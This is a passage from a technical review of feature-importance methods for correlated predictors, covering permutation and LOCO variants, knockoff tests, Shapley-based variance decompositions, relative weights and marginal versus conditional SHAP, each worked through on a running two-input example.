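Hooker and Mentch advise analysts to remove the input and retrain the model, or to resample the input conditional on the others. They also suggest shuffling the input before retraining, which makes it useless but keeps the number of columns the same, so the old and new models are easier to compare. In a linear model, all of these scores are proportional to b²(1 − ρ²). In the ten-input simulation, they gave the same ranking, apart from random variation.

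Whether the model is retrained after shuffling can change practical conclusions. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest on hourly bicycle rentals with 14 inputs. Temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after shuffling. An analyst who kept only the top inputs could have kept temperature and dropped the year. They warn that this might harm later analysis.

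Conditional resampling requires a model of how the inputs depend on one another. *xplainfi* offers several. One assumes a joint normal distribution, which is fast but handles only continuous inputs. Others use trees or forests, which can also handle categories but may take longer. An older method for random forests groups cases with similar values of the inputs correlated with the one being shuffled, then shuffles only within each group. Zhu and Apley observe that if there are many correlated inputs, the groups must be wide to contain enough cases, so the shuffled values may still be implausible.

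They were replying in December 2025 to a later version of the advice, by Hooker, Mentch and Siyu Zhou. Their main objection is that conditional scores understate inputs that matter. If the running example had a third, independent input with a coefficient of 0.5, that input's conditional importance would be 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. This exceeds the 0.38 for X1, even though X1's coefficient is twice as large. As the correlation between X1 and X2 approaches 1, X1's conditional importance falls to zero while its coefficient stays the same.

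Zhu and Apley want an input's score to depend only on its own term in the model when that term does not interact with other inputs. They argue that somebody may later control the inputs independently, which would break the correlation and make the full coefficient matter. This is a good reason when the goal is to understand the fitted model, but a weaker one when deciding whether to pay for a measurement, because a low conditional score correctly indicates that the other inputs can replace the one being measured.

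### Accumulating small changes

Zhu and Apley propose a score that measures reliance on an input without large jumps away from the data. It builds on accumulated local effects (ALE), a method for plotting how predictions change with an input. The path-based version works as follows:

1. Divide the input's range into intervals that contain about equally many cases.
2. For each case, move the input from the lower to the upper end of its interval, leave the other inputs alone, and record the change in the prediction.
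3. Join these changes into paths, taking one from each interval. Each path gives a curve for the prediction across the input's whole range.
4. Compute the variance of the curves, over both the values of the input and the different paths.

In the running example, the correct model predicts X1. Moving X1 across an interval changes the prediction by the width of the interval, so every path gives a straight line with slope 1, and the variance is 1. Moving X2 changes nothing, so its score is 0. In any linear model with standardised inputs, an input's score is its squared coefficient, b², however correlated the inputs are. If the model is also correct, the score is half the permutation importance.

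If the input interacts with others, the changes within an interval differ between cases, and the score depends on how these changes are joined into paths across intervals. One rule joins the smallest changes from each interval into one path, the next smallest into another, and so on. This inflates scores for jagged models such as random forests, because random dips end up in one path and random rises in another. A second rule joins changes from cases with similar values of the other inputs, which lets some of the noise cancel.

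Zhu and Apley tested permutation and path-based scores on two inputs with a correlation of about 0.97 and nearly equal effects. They trained 100 neural networks, each on a different sample of 200 cases. The two inputs had similar permutation scores on average, as they should, but the scores varied widely from network to network. The most extreme pair of permutation scores was 0.20 and 0.93, while the most extreme pair of path-based scores was 0.20 and 0.38. These figures are square roots of the original scores.

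Their other simulation used 10,000 cases and four inputs, with a correlation of 0.9 between X2 and X3. X1 and X2 should tie for first because they interact, and X3 should come next. X4 had no effect. The table gives the square roots of the scores, and the ALE scores use the second joining rule.

| Input | Permutation, neural network | Permutation, random forest | Path-based ALE, neural network | Path-based ALE, random forest |
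|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2.31 | 2.29 | 1.63 | 1.69 |
| X2 | 2.32 | 1.87 | 1.63 | 1.65 |
| X3 | 1.58 | 2.01 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| X4 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Shuffling ranked X3 above X2 for the forest but not for the network, although the two models predicted about equally well on real cases. The path-based scores kept the intended order for both models. They were also faster, at about 3 seconds per input, compared with 10 seconds to a minute for 50 shuffles.

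The simulations show that path-based ALE can be more dependable than shuffling for measuring reliance on an input. Zhu and Apley did not compare it with conditional scores, which they considered unsuitable. The method also does not settle how much weight near-copies deserve. In the running example, it gives the ridge model's inputs scores of 0.53 and 0.05, the squares of that model's coefficients. Even small moves are risky when the correlation is very high. At a correlation of 0.99, X1 has a standard deviation of only 0.14 among cases with the same X2, so moving X1 across a wider interval can still produce combinations unlike any in the data.

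### Two repairs of LOCO

Verdinelli and Wasserman also regard the squared coefficient as the natural measure of importance in a linear model, and modify LOCO to recover it. Their normalised LOCO divides the loss from removing an input by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs cannot explain. For X1 in the running example, this gives 0.19 / 0.19 = 1.

Normalised LOCO uses only combinations of inputs that occur in the data, but in non-linear models the correlation can still raise or lower the score. The estimate can also be poor. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated a linear target with 21 correlated inputs, where the input of interest had a coefficient of 5. With standard random forests, the square root of the score was below 5, and the shortfall grew with the correlation. Fitting a linear regression first and training the forest on its errors largely removed this bias, but this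 relies on the true relation being close to linear.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies any error in the estimated removal loss. At a correlation of 0.99, the unexplained variance is about 0.02, so the error becomes about 50 times as large. For exact copies, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

Decorrelated LOCO asks what the score would be if the input were independent of the others but the relation between inputs and target stayed the same. To compute it:

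1. Pair each value of the input with the other inputs of every case.
2. Predict the target for each pair.
3. For each setting of the other inputs, measure how much the prediction varies with the input.
4. Average this variance over the settings and divide it by the variance of the input.

In the running example, the correct model again gives 1 for X1 and 0 for X2. In theory this also removes the effect of correlation in non-linear models, but many of the pairs never occur in the data, so the model must again extrapolate. In one simulation, the target was five times the input plus noise, and another input was roughly three times the square of that input. Few of the artificial pairs resembled real cases, and the estimated score was far too low.

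Decorrelated LOCO has another bias, which comes from errors in the estimated prediction function. This bias is proportional to the errors, so halving them only halves it, whereas in ordinary LOCO the bias is proportional to their square and would fall to a quarter. A correction exists in theory, but it requires an estimate of how often each combination of inputs occurs, and that estimate is least accurate when correlation is strong.

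Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that no measure is perfect and recommend normalised LOCO. They say that when inputs are exact copies of each other, the decorrelated score is still meaningful, but the data do not identify it. They prefer that answer to a score of zero.

### Testing whether an input adds anything

Estimated scores are rarely exactly zero, so analysts often want a test. The usual hypothesis is that the input adds no information about the target beyond what the other inputs provide, as with X2 in the running example. A test with a 5 per cent error rate should wrongly reject this hypothesis for only 5 per cent of the inputs for which it is true.

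Plain permutation importance can fail this requirement when inputs are correlated. Chamma and colleagues derive its value for an idle input in a linear model with slightly wrong coefficients. In the running example, with fitted coefficients b1 and b2, the score of X2 on unlimited test data is

2ρ · b2 · (1 − b1)

The score is zero when the inputs are uncorrelated. When they are correlated, the estimates b1 and b2 tend to err in opposite directions, so b2 is usually positive when b1 is below 1 and negative when b1 is above 1. In both cases, the product b2(1 − b1) is positive. For least squares with 100 training cases and a correlation of 0.9, the average score is about 0.09. Only more training data shrinks this false signal, and a larger test set makes it look more certain.

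Conditional replacement removes the false signal, as it did for the ridge model. In simulations with 300 cases and 100 inputs in ten correlated blocks, Chamma and colleagues found that tests based on plain permutation exceeded the intended error rate as correlation rose. Their conditional version, which also used neural networks, stayed within it. The two methods ranked relevant inputs above idle ones almost equally well, so they differed in how many false positives they produced.

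They also compared nine methods on 1,000 cases with 50 inputs and correlations of 0.8 within blocks. LOCO and a method using artificial copies called knockoffs controlled their error rates but had little power, so they often missed inputs that mattered. Conditional permutation with a neural network controlled errors and had high power. On data from 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study, plain permutation found 66 brain measurements important for predicting age, and the conditional test rejected 16 of them. Nobody knows which of these measurements truly matter, so the result shows only that the conditional test was stricter.

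The guarantee that Chamma and colleagues prove holds as the training and test sets both grow without limit. It requires the average score divided by its standard error to follow a normal distribution when the input is idle. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) casts doubt on this, because an idle input's score and its variability both shrink towards zero, and the usual normal approximation then fails. The same problem affects LOCO. Adding a safety margin to the standard error restores control of false positives but reduces power. Thirion co-wrote both papers, so the later one amounts to a partial correction of the earlier.

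### Knockoffs and high correlation

Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015 for choosing inputs while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of idle inputs among those chosen. The method has three steps:

1. Create an artificial copy of every input without using the target. Swapping any inputs with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
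2. Score the inputs and the copies together, for example with a lasso, and subtract each copy's score from the original's.
3. Choose the inputs whose difference exceeds a threshold.

For an idle input, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the large negative differences indicate how many large positive ones are due to chance. To limit the false discovery rate to q, the method picks the lowest threshold t for which

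(1 + number of differences at or below −t) / (number at or above t) ≤ q

With q = 0.1, a threshold is acceptable if it gives 20 large positive differences and one large negative one, because 2/20 = 0.1. At this level the method must select at least ten inputs or none, so it could never select X1 in the two-input running example. Its guarantee holds for any sample size, but only if the analyst knows the distribution of the inputs.

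High correlation reduces power because the copies must resemble the originals closely. In the running example, swapping X1 with its copy must not change its correlation with X2, so the copy of X1 must also have a correlation of 0.9 with X2. Let c be the correlation between each input and its own copy. The difference X1 − X2 and the corresponding difference between the copies both have variance 2(1 − ρ), and their covariance is 2(c − ρ). A covariance cannot be more negative than minus that variance, so

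c ≥ 2ρ − 1

When the correlation between the inputs is 0.9, each copy has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original. When it is 0.99, that minimum rises to 0.98. A model can then use the copy of X1 almost as well as X1 itself, so their scores differ little.

Other tests of the same hypothesis face a similar limit. The conditional randomisation test repeatedly replaces one input with random draws from its distribution given the other inputs, then checks whether the real column scores unusually high. The test is exact at any sample size if the distribution of the inputs is known. But in the running example, each replacement has a correlation of 0.81 with the original X1, about the same as the best knockoff. Much of the lost power therefore comes from testing what an input adds beyond its near-copies.

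### Tests with fewer assumptions

Many tests that work with any model hold back some cases for testing, which leaves fewer for training. Semi-knockoffs avoid this split. The method builds two replacements for each input, one from a prediction based on the other inputs and one from a prediction based on the other inputs and the target. It adds a shuffled prediction error to each prediction, then compares the model's errors under the two replacements.

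If an input is idle, as X2 is in the running example, knowing the target does not help predict it, so neither replacement has an advantage. For X1, knowing the target reduces the variance of the prediction error from 0.19 to 0.16. The replacement then also follows the target, so the model's mean squared error is 1 instead of 1.38. The difference of 0.38 equals the conditional importance of X1.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the method controls both false positives and the false discovery rate in finite samples if the analyst knows the two prediction rules exactly. In practice, the analyst must estimate the rules. The researchers prove that, for certain estimates, the two sets of errors become alike for an idle input as the sample grows, but the argument that the test remains valid also relies on a conjecture.

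One of their simulations closely resembles the running example. It had 300 cases and 50 inputs, of which only one was relevant and another was an idle near-copy of it, with a correlation of 0.89. Semi-knockoffs with five shuffles per case had the highest power of the methods tested. On breast cancer data, they selected some of the real inputs and rarely selected an artificial idle input that had a correlation of 0.6 with the real ones.

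An analyst must also decide whether the conclusion should apply to one fitted model, to a training method or to the process that produced the data. The *xplainfi* package separates these aims. A test on one set of new cases can support a conclusion about a fixed model, but a conclusion about a training method requires repeated training on different samples. The package warns users who request its corrected t-test with fewer than ten repetitions. It also applies that test to LOCO, although nobody has specifically studied how well the test works there. The quality of the package's conditional tests also depends on the method used to generate replacement values.

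Even a valid test cannot choose between exact copies. Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that the set of inputs that add information is unique only under an assumption that rules out inputs determined exactly by the others. Chamma and colleagues say that near-copies score zero because of how conditional importance is defined, not because of their procedure. They recommend dealing with such inputs before the analysis and propose testing groups of inputs as future work.

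## How can explained variance be divided among correlated predictors?

The scores from shuffling or removing inputs do not add up to the variance the model explains. In the running example, removing X1 reduces the explained variance by 0.19 and removing X2 does not reduce it, which leaves 0.81 unassigned. Other methods divide the total explained variance among the inputs, and they differ mainly in how they assign the 0.81.

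### Unique and shared parts

Commonality analysis splits explained variance into parts that belong to a single input and parts that several inputs share. Let V(S) be the variance that the best model explains when it uses only the inputs in the set S. For two inputs, the parts are

unique part of X1 = V(X1, X2) − V(X2) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19
unique part of X2 = V(X1, X2) − V(X1) = 1 − 1 = 0
shared part = V(X1) + V(X2) − V(X1, X2) = 1 + 0.81 − 1 = 0.81

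Three inputs give seven parts: one for each input, one for each pair and one for all three together. Ten inputs give 1,023.

Adding up what each input explains alone counts the shared part twice, so the total here would be 1.81. For this reason, *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010) rejects squared correlations with the target as a general measure of importance.

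A shared part can also be negative, which means that the inputs together explain more than the sum of what each explains alone. In the earlier heartbeat example, the channel that contains the brain signal explains 0.5 of the signal's variance alone, the heartbeat channel alone explains none, and both together explain all of it. Their unique parts are therefore 1 and 0.5, respectively, and the shared part is −0.5.

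Another way to split the variance uses the earlier formula for the variance of the target in a linear model. *Decomposition of Explained Variation in the Linear Mixed Model* (2022) describes the terms β²·Var(X) as direct contributions of single inputs, and the term that depends on the correlation as a joint contribution of the pair. In the running example β2 is 0, so all the explained variance is a direct contribution of X1. A measure associated with the statistician John Pratt gives each input its direct contribution plus half of its joint contributions, and this share can be negative. If the target were 1.5·X1 − 0.5·X2 + noise, the explained variance would be 1.15, and Pratt's shares would be 1.575 for X1 and −0.425 for X2.

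### The Shapley value and general dominance

The Shapley value comes from economics, where it divides what a team produces among its members. Applied to explained variance, it gives input j the share

φ_j = (1/d) · Σ [V(S and j) − V(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

Here d is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Adding the inputs to the model one at a time, recording how much each one increases the explained variance, and averaging these increases over all possible orders gives the same result.

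In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two inputs get equal shares if they add the same amount to every set of other inputs.
- Dummy: an input gets nothing if it adds nothing to any set.
- Additivity: if one total is the sum of two others, each input's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

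When this formula divides explained variance in linear regression, it is called general dominance or LMG (after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold). *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) lists at least four later groups of researchers who rediscovered it. The same formula can also divide a single prediction.

The running example has two possible orders:

| Order | X1 adds | X2 adds |
|---|---|---|
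| X1, then X2 | 1 | 0 |
| X2, then X1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.595 | 0.405 |

With two inputs, general dominance gives each one its unique part plus half of the shared part. With more inputs, it divides every shared part equally among the inputs that share it. In the running example, the shares at a correlation of ρ are 1 − ρ²/2 and ρ²/2, or 0.51 and 0.49 at ρ = 0.99.

The dummy axiom does not help the analyst detect that X2 is idle, because X2 does not count as a dummy. It adds nothing once X1 is in the model, but it adds 0.81 to an empty model.

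### The case for using it with dependent inputs

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, compare the Shapley value with an extension of the analysis of variance (ANOVA) to dependent inputs, which splits a function into effects of single inputs, pairs and larger groups. The extension requires the joint probability density to stay above some fixed fraction of what it would be if the inputs were independent, and even normally distributed inputs fail this condition if they are correlated. It can also give negative importance, so an input that the function does not depend on can rank above one that it does.

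The Shapley value avoids both problems. It exists for any function with finite variance, and it is never negative, because an extra input cannot reduce the variance that the best model explains. It also stays the same if an analyst replaces an input with its logarithm or any other reversible transformation. If two inputs determine each other exactly, they get equal shares.

Owen and Prieur illustrate impossible combinations with sea turtles. One input records whether a turtle is carrying eggs and the other records whether it is male, so no turtle can be both. Suppose half of the turtles are male and 20 per cent carry eggs. Males weigh 10 kg less than females without eggs, and females with eggs weigh 10 kg more. The variance of weight between these groups is 61. On its own, carrying eggs explains 42.25 of this variance and being male explains 49, so the Shapley shares are 44 and 56 per cent.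 The calculation uses only the three kinds of turtle that exist.

Increasing the correlation between two predictors can move their shares further apart before bringing them closer together. For the function exp(2·X1 + X2) with standard normal inputs, X1's share under Owen and Prieur's formula is 68 per cent at a correlation of 0, 71 per cent at 0.5, 68 per cent at 0.9 and 53 per cent at 0.99.

These properties show that the Shapley value is well defined for dependent inputs, but not that it measures what an analyst wants to know. *Decomposition of Explained Variation in the Linear Mixed Model* says it is unclear how to interpret what general dominance estimates. Owen and Prieur's definition is precise, so the objection is better understood as doubt about the estimate's usefulness, since few decisions depend on what an input would add when inputs enter in a random order. General dominance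 averages over all the orders in which inputs can enter the regression, so it does not depend on the order, contrary to what the same paper says.

### Giving an idle input no share

Barry Feldman's proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD) adds the requirement, called exclusion, that an input with a true coefficient of zero should get no share. It also averages over orders, but weights them unequally. To weight an order, the analyst calculates how much the remaining inputs add to the explained variance after each step, multiplies these amounts and takes the reciprocal. The analyst then scales the weights to sum to 1.

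In the running example, X2 adds nothing after X1, while X1 adds 0.19 after X2. The reciprocal of zero is infinite, so the order that starts with X1 gets all the weight. PMVD therefore gives X1 the full 1 and X2 nothing. For any two standardised inputs, it divides the explained variance in proportion to the squared coefficients:

share of X1 = b1² / (b1² + b2²)

Coleman also gives a faster recursion for PMVD, but as printed it would assign the inputs 0.55 and 0.45, which violates exclusion. It gives the right answer if it starts from the variance each set of inputs explains beyond the remaining inputs, instead of the variance the set explains alone.

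PMVD is very sensitive to sampling error when the predictors are highly correlated. Suppose the correlation is 0.99 and a small sample gives coefficients of 0.3 for X1 and 0.7 for X2, when the true values are 1 and 0. PMVD then assigns 16 per cent of the explained variance to X1, instead of the 100 per cent it would assign with the true coefficients. General dominance assigns 49.6 per cent instead of 51. Coleman cites simulations in which PMVD had wider confidence intervals than general dominance with correlated inputs and narrower ones with uncorrelated inputs.

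The steadier shares do not make general dominance better at finding the driver. For two standardised inputs, the gap between their general dominance shares is

φ_1 − φ_2 = (1 − ρ²)(b1² − b2²)

Both methods therefore rank the two inputs in the same order as their squared coefficients in every sample. They rank the idle input first equally often, but at a correlation of 0.99 general dominance puts it ahead by only a tiny margin.

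Coleman recommends general dominance for explanation and PMVD for prediction, partly because general dominance is compatible with any causal structure among the inputs. For example, X2 deserves credit if it acts on the target through X1, and general dominance gives it 0.405. But general dominance gives X2 the same credit if X2 is only a by-product of X1. PMVD gives it 0 in both cases.

### Relative weights

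General dominance needs a regression for every set of inputs, or more than a billion regressions for 30 inputs. Relative weights, which Jeff Johnson proposed in 2000, approximate it with a single matrix calculation. Abraham Genizi had published the same division in 1993. The method has three steps:

1. Replace the inputs with uncorrelated stand-ins that are as close to them as possible.
2. Score each stand-in by the variance that it explains.
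3. Pass each score back to the original inputs in proportion to their squared correlations with the stand-in.

For step 1, let the columns of a matrix X hold the inputs, each centred and scaled so that its squares sum to 1. Of all uncorrelated sets with the same scale, the one with the smallest total squared distance from the inputs is

Z = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2)

For two inputs, this means that

X1 = a·Z1 + b·Z2
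X2 = b·Z1 + a·Z2

where a = ½(√(1 + ρ) + √(1 − ρ)) and b = ½(√(1 + ρ) − √(1 − ρ)). At a correlation of 0.9, a is 0.847 and b is 0.531.

In the running example, the explained part of the target is X1, so in step 2 Z1 scores a² = 0.718 and Z2 scores b² = 0.282. The CAR score stops here and assigns these values to X1 and X2. But each stand-in is a blend of both inputs, and the correlation between Z1 and X1 is only 0.847.

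Step 3 takes account of this blending:

X1: 0.718 × 0.718 + 0.282 × 0.282 = 0.595
X2: 0.282 × 0.718 + 0.718 × 0.282 = 0.405

These are the general dominance shares, and the two methods agree for any target when there are two inputs. Let s1 and s2 be the covariances of the target with the two stand-ins. General dominance gives X1 half of V(X1, X2) + V(X1) − V(X2), which is

½[s1² + s2² + (a·s1 + b·s2)² − (b·s1 + a·s2)²]
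= ½[s1² + s2² + (a² − b²)(s1² − s2²)]
= a²·s1² + b²·s2²

The last line uses a² + b² = 1, and it is the relative weight of X1.

The table compares the methods on the running example.

| Method | X1, correlation 0.9 | X2, correlation 0.9 | X1, correlation 0.99 | X2, correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General dominance | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Relative weights | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
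| CAR scores | 0.718 | 0.282 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| PMVD | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### How good is the approximation?

With three or more inputs, relative weights and general dominance usually differ. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, measured the difference in simulations with 3 to 10 inputs. They criticise an earlier simulation study because its code could generate impossible correlation matrices and covered only some of the possible correlation patterns. Their simulations covered these patterns much more evenly and tried 100 targets with each, for a total of a million cases with three inputs alone.

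On average, relative weights put about 97 per cent of pairs of inputs in the same order as general dominance when there were three inputs, and about 94 per cent when there were ten. When principal components were used as the stand-ins in step 1, the agreement was no better than chance. With two inputs, for example, the principal components are proportional to X1 + X2 and X1 − X2, and both inputs have the same squared correlation with each component. Step 3 therefore gives each input half of the explained variance, whatever the target is.

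Relative weights also have a weakness that Chang and Chen call "leveling". When all the inputs rise and fall together, each has fairly similar correlations with all the stand-ins, so step 3 pulls the shares towards the average. In data on the job performance of 324 people, general dominance gave the strongest of seven predictors 21.3 per cent of the explained variance, and relative weights gave it 19.1 per cent. The predictor "written and oral communication" ranked fifth under general dominance and third under relative weights.

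An older method by Green, Carroll and DeSarbo (GCD) uses the same stand-ins but changes step 3: it regresses each stand-in on the inputs and divides that stand-in's score among them in proportion to the squared coefficients. In the job data, it gave the strongest predictor 22.5 per cent and ranked the inputs more like general dominance did.

Chang and Chen (2026), in *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation*, trace a different fault in GCD to unequal variance inflation factors (VIFs). They average each input's share over all possible targets, with every direction in the space of the inputs equally likely. General dominance gives each of p inputs an average share of 1/p, whereas GCD tends to favour inputs with high VIFs before the analyst has chosen a target. In an example with ten inputs, GCD gave one input an average of 25.8 per cent instead of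 10.

The cause is visible in the table of proportions that step 3 uses, with a row for each input and a column for each stand-in. Every column sums to 1, because the method passes on each score in full. A row that sums to 2.58 gives its input 2.58 times the fair average. Chang and Chen correct this with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which rescales the columns and rows in turn until all of them sum to 1. They recommend the following methods:

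| Largest VIF divided by p | Largest eigenvalue divided by √p | Recommended method |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Below 0.9 | Relative weights |
| Below 4 | 0.9 or more | Corrected GCD |
| 4 or more | Below 1.5 | Relative weights |
| 4 or more | 1.5 or more | Corrected GCD |

The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix measures how strongly the inputs move together. It is 1 when they are uncorrelated and p, the number of inputs, when they are all copies of one another.

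These recommendations describe averages over many targets and can fail for a particular one. Suppose that the running example had a third input, also idle, and that every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.9. The largest VIF divided by p is then 2.3, and the largest eigenvalue divided by √p is 1.6, so the table recommends corrected GCD. The shares are:

| Method | X1 | Each idle input |
|---|---|---|
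| General dominance | 0.446 | 0.277 |
| Relative weights | 0.433 | 0.284 |
| GCD, corrected or not | 0.508 | 0.246 |

Relative weights make the shares slightly more equal, but they are much closer to general dominance than GCD is. Chang and Chen derive exact formulas for equal correlations like these and conclude that relative weights shrink differences too much. However, their formulas use a different benchmark, which keeps the stand-ins and uses general dominance only for step 3. In this example, that benchmark gives X1 a share of 0.470, which is further from the general dominance share than the relative weight is.

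Chang and Chen describe their thresholds as practical guides and tested them with at most ten inputs. General dominance takes 1,023 regressions for ten inputs, which a computer can usually run quickly, so an analyst rarely needs an approximation at that size. Approximations matter most with more inputs, which these simulations did not cover.

In 2014, Thomas and others raised the more basic objection that the reasoning behind step 3 is flawed. They argued that analysts should stop using relative weights, even though the results resemble general dominance. Chang and Chen reply that the original reasoning does not matter if the method is simply a way to approximate general dominance. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it leaves relative weights with no independent justification, so they are only as meaningful as general dominance. Nobody has fully explained why the approximation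 works as well as it does.

### Extending the idea to non-linear models

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, extend relative weights to non-linear models. Their method (DFI) follows the same three steps:

1. Convert the inputs into independent latent variables Z, which play the part of the stand-ins.
2. Score each latent variable by the average variance that remains in the prediction when all the other latent variables stay fixed.
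3. Multiply this variance by the squared rate at which an input changes with the latent variable, average over the cases, and add up the results for that input.

In symbols, input l gets the score

φ(X_l) = Σ_j E[ Var(η(Z) | all latent variables except Z_j) · (∂X_l/∂Z_j)² ]

where η(Z) is the best prediction from the latent variables and E is the average over cases. If Z does not determine the inputs exactly, the average of X_l given Z takes the place of X_l.

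By default, step 1 uses optimal transport, which finds the conversion that moves the cases as little as possible. For normally distributed inputs, this gives the same stand-ins as relative weights, so the running example again gives 0.595 and 0.405. DFI does not refit the model for different sets of inputs, and in simulations it was much faster than sampled Shapley values. It also provides confidence intervals, but the theory behind them fails when the true score is zero.

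The scores depend on the conversion, or transport map, in step 1. Du and colleagues also discuss a triangular map, which takes the inputs in a chosen order and keeps only the new information in each one. If X2 comes first in the running example, a version with normal latent variables is

Z1 = X2
Z2 = (X1 − 0.9·X2) / √0.19

The latent scores are 0.81 and 0.19. X2 changes one for one with Z1, so it gets 0.81. X1 gets 0.81 × 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.19 = 0.69. The order of the inputs therefore affects the result:

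| Transport map | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Least movement | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| Triangular, X1 first | 1 | 0.81 |
| Triangular, X2 first | 0.69 | 0.81 |

When X2 comes first, the input with no effect on the output ranks above the one that drives it. The triangular scores also add up to more than the explained variance of 1, so they no longer divide it among the inputs.

Du and colleagues say that this dependence is not a defect, because other importance scores also depend on choices such as the loss function. They advise analysts to report the map and check how sensitive the conclusions are to the settings. But an analyst can often choose a loss function based on the consequences of errors, and rarely has a comparable practical reason to prefer one map.

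Even with a fixed map, DFI scores do not always sum to the explained variance. If the target is the product of two independent standard normal inputs plus noise, the explained variance is 1. General dominance assigns ½ to each input, while DFI assigns 1 to each because it counts their interaction in full for both.

DFI can also credit an input that does not help predict the target. Let U be a standard normal input, let the target be U plus noise, and let the second input be (U² − 1)/√2. The second input determines the size of U but not its sign, so the target averages 0 at every value of the second input. General dominance gives U a share of 1 and the second input a share of 0. Du and colleagues use U itself as the latent variable in one of their examples, and with that choice their formula gives U a score of 1 and the second input a score of 2.

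They report a simulation with a similar pair of inputs in which both DFI and the Shapley value credited the squared input. The exact Shapley value of that input is zero, so its Shapley credit must come from estimation error. DFI credits it by design, because that input varies with a latent variable that predicts the target.

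## Why do versions of SHAP credit the same input differently?

General dominance uses the Shapley formula to divide the variance that the inputs explain across a whole population. SHAP uses the same formula to divide among the inputs the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction.

The formula adds inputs one at a time, so it needs a prediction from the model when only some inputs are known. A trained model normally requires a value for every input. SHAP therefore fills in the absent inputs many times and averages the resulting predictions. There are two main ways to fill them in:

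- Marginal SHAP draws the absent inputs from their overall distribution, whatever the known inputs are.
- Conditional SHAP draws them from the values that occur together with the known inputs.

The two versions agree if the known and absent inputs are independent, because the two distributions are then the same, but they can credit the same input very differently if the known and absent inputs are correlated.

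### The running example, worked both ways

In the running example, the best model's prediction is the value of X1, and its average prediction is 0. When X1 and X2 are both 1, the prediction is 1, so SHAP divides a total credit of 1 among the inputs.

| Known inputs | Average prediction, marginal | Average prediction, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

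The versions differ only when X2 is known and X1 is absent. Marginal SHAP then draws X1 from the whole population, where its mean is 0. Conditional SHAP draws X1 from cases in which X2 is 1, where its mean is 0.9.

Each input's share is its average contribution over the two orders. In each line below, the first term is for the order in which the input comes first:

marginal share of X1 = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1
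marginal share of X2 = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

conditional share of X1 = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55
conditional share of X2 = ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45

Conditional SHAP thus gives 45 per cent of the credit to an input that the model never uses. It can give that input a nonzero share even when the prediction is average. If X1 is 0 and X2 is 1, the model predicts its average of 0, but conditional SHAP gives −0.45 to X1 and 0.45 to X2, while marginal SHAP gives 0 to both.

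For a linear model, the marginal share of an input is its coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). This share therefore depends heavily on how the training method split the weight between the inputs. The next table shows four linear models that all predict 1 when both inputs are 1.

| Coefficients | Marginal, any correlation | Conditional, correlation 0.9 | Conditional, exact copies |
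|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 |

An analyst can tell which of these models they have from its marginal SHAP values. Conditional SHAP values are nearly the same for all of them, and identical when the inputs are exact copies of each other.

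### The case for marginal SHAP

When Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised SHAP in 2017, they defined it with conditional averages. These are hard to compute, so they assumed that the inputs were independent and used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal averages are the right definition.

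The real features of a person or object are different from the numbers a user enters into a model. Real features may affect one another in unknown ways, but a user can change one entered number without changing the others. To measure how the numbers affect the output, we would set some of them by hand and let the rest vary as they normally do. The average output would be exactly the marginal average, and computing it requires no causal knowledge about the outside world.

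Janzing and colleagues support the argument with a case much like the running example. Two yes/no inputs, coded 1 and 0, are always equal, and the model returns the first. Conditional SHAP gives the second input a share of ¼ or −¼, although changing it would never change the output. This share would mislead someone checking how a program uses its inputs.

### The case for conditional SHAP

Like shuffling, the experiment that Janzing and colleagues describe can involve combinations of inputs that never occur, for which a flexible model's output is largely arbitrary. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, therefore keep the conditional definition and try to estimate it better. They note that the conditional average is the best guess of the model's prediction, by squared error, for someone who knows only some of the inputs. An input's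 conditional share thus measures how much knowing its value improves that guess. In simulations, their estimates were more accurate than those from the usual method, but they counted the conditional values as the truth, so the simulations cannot show that those values are the right ones to use.

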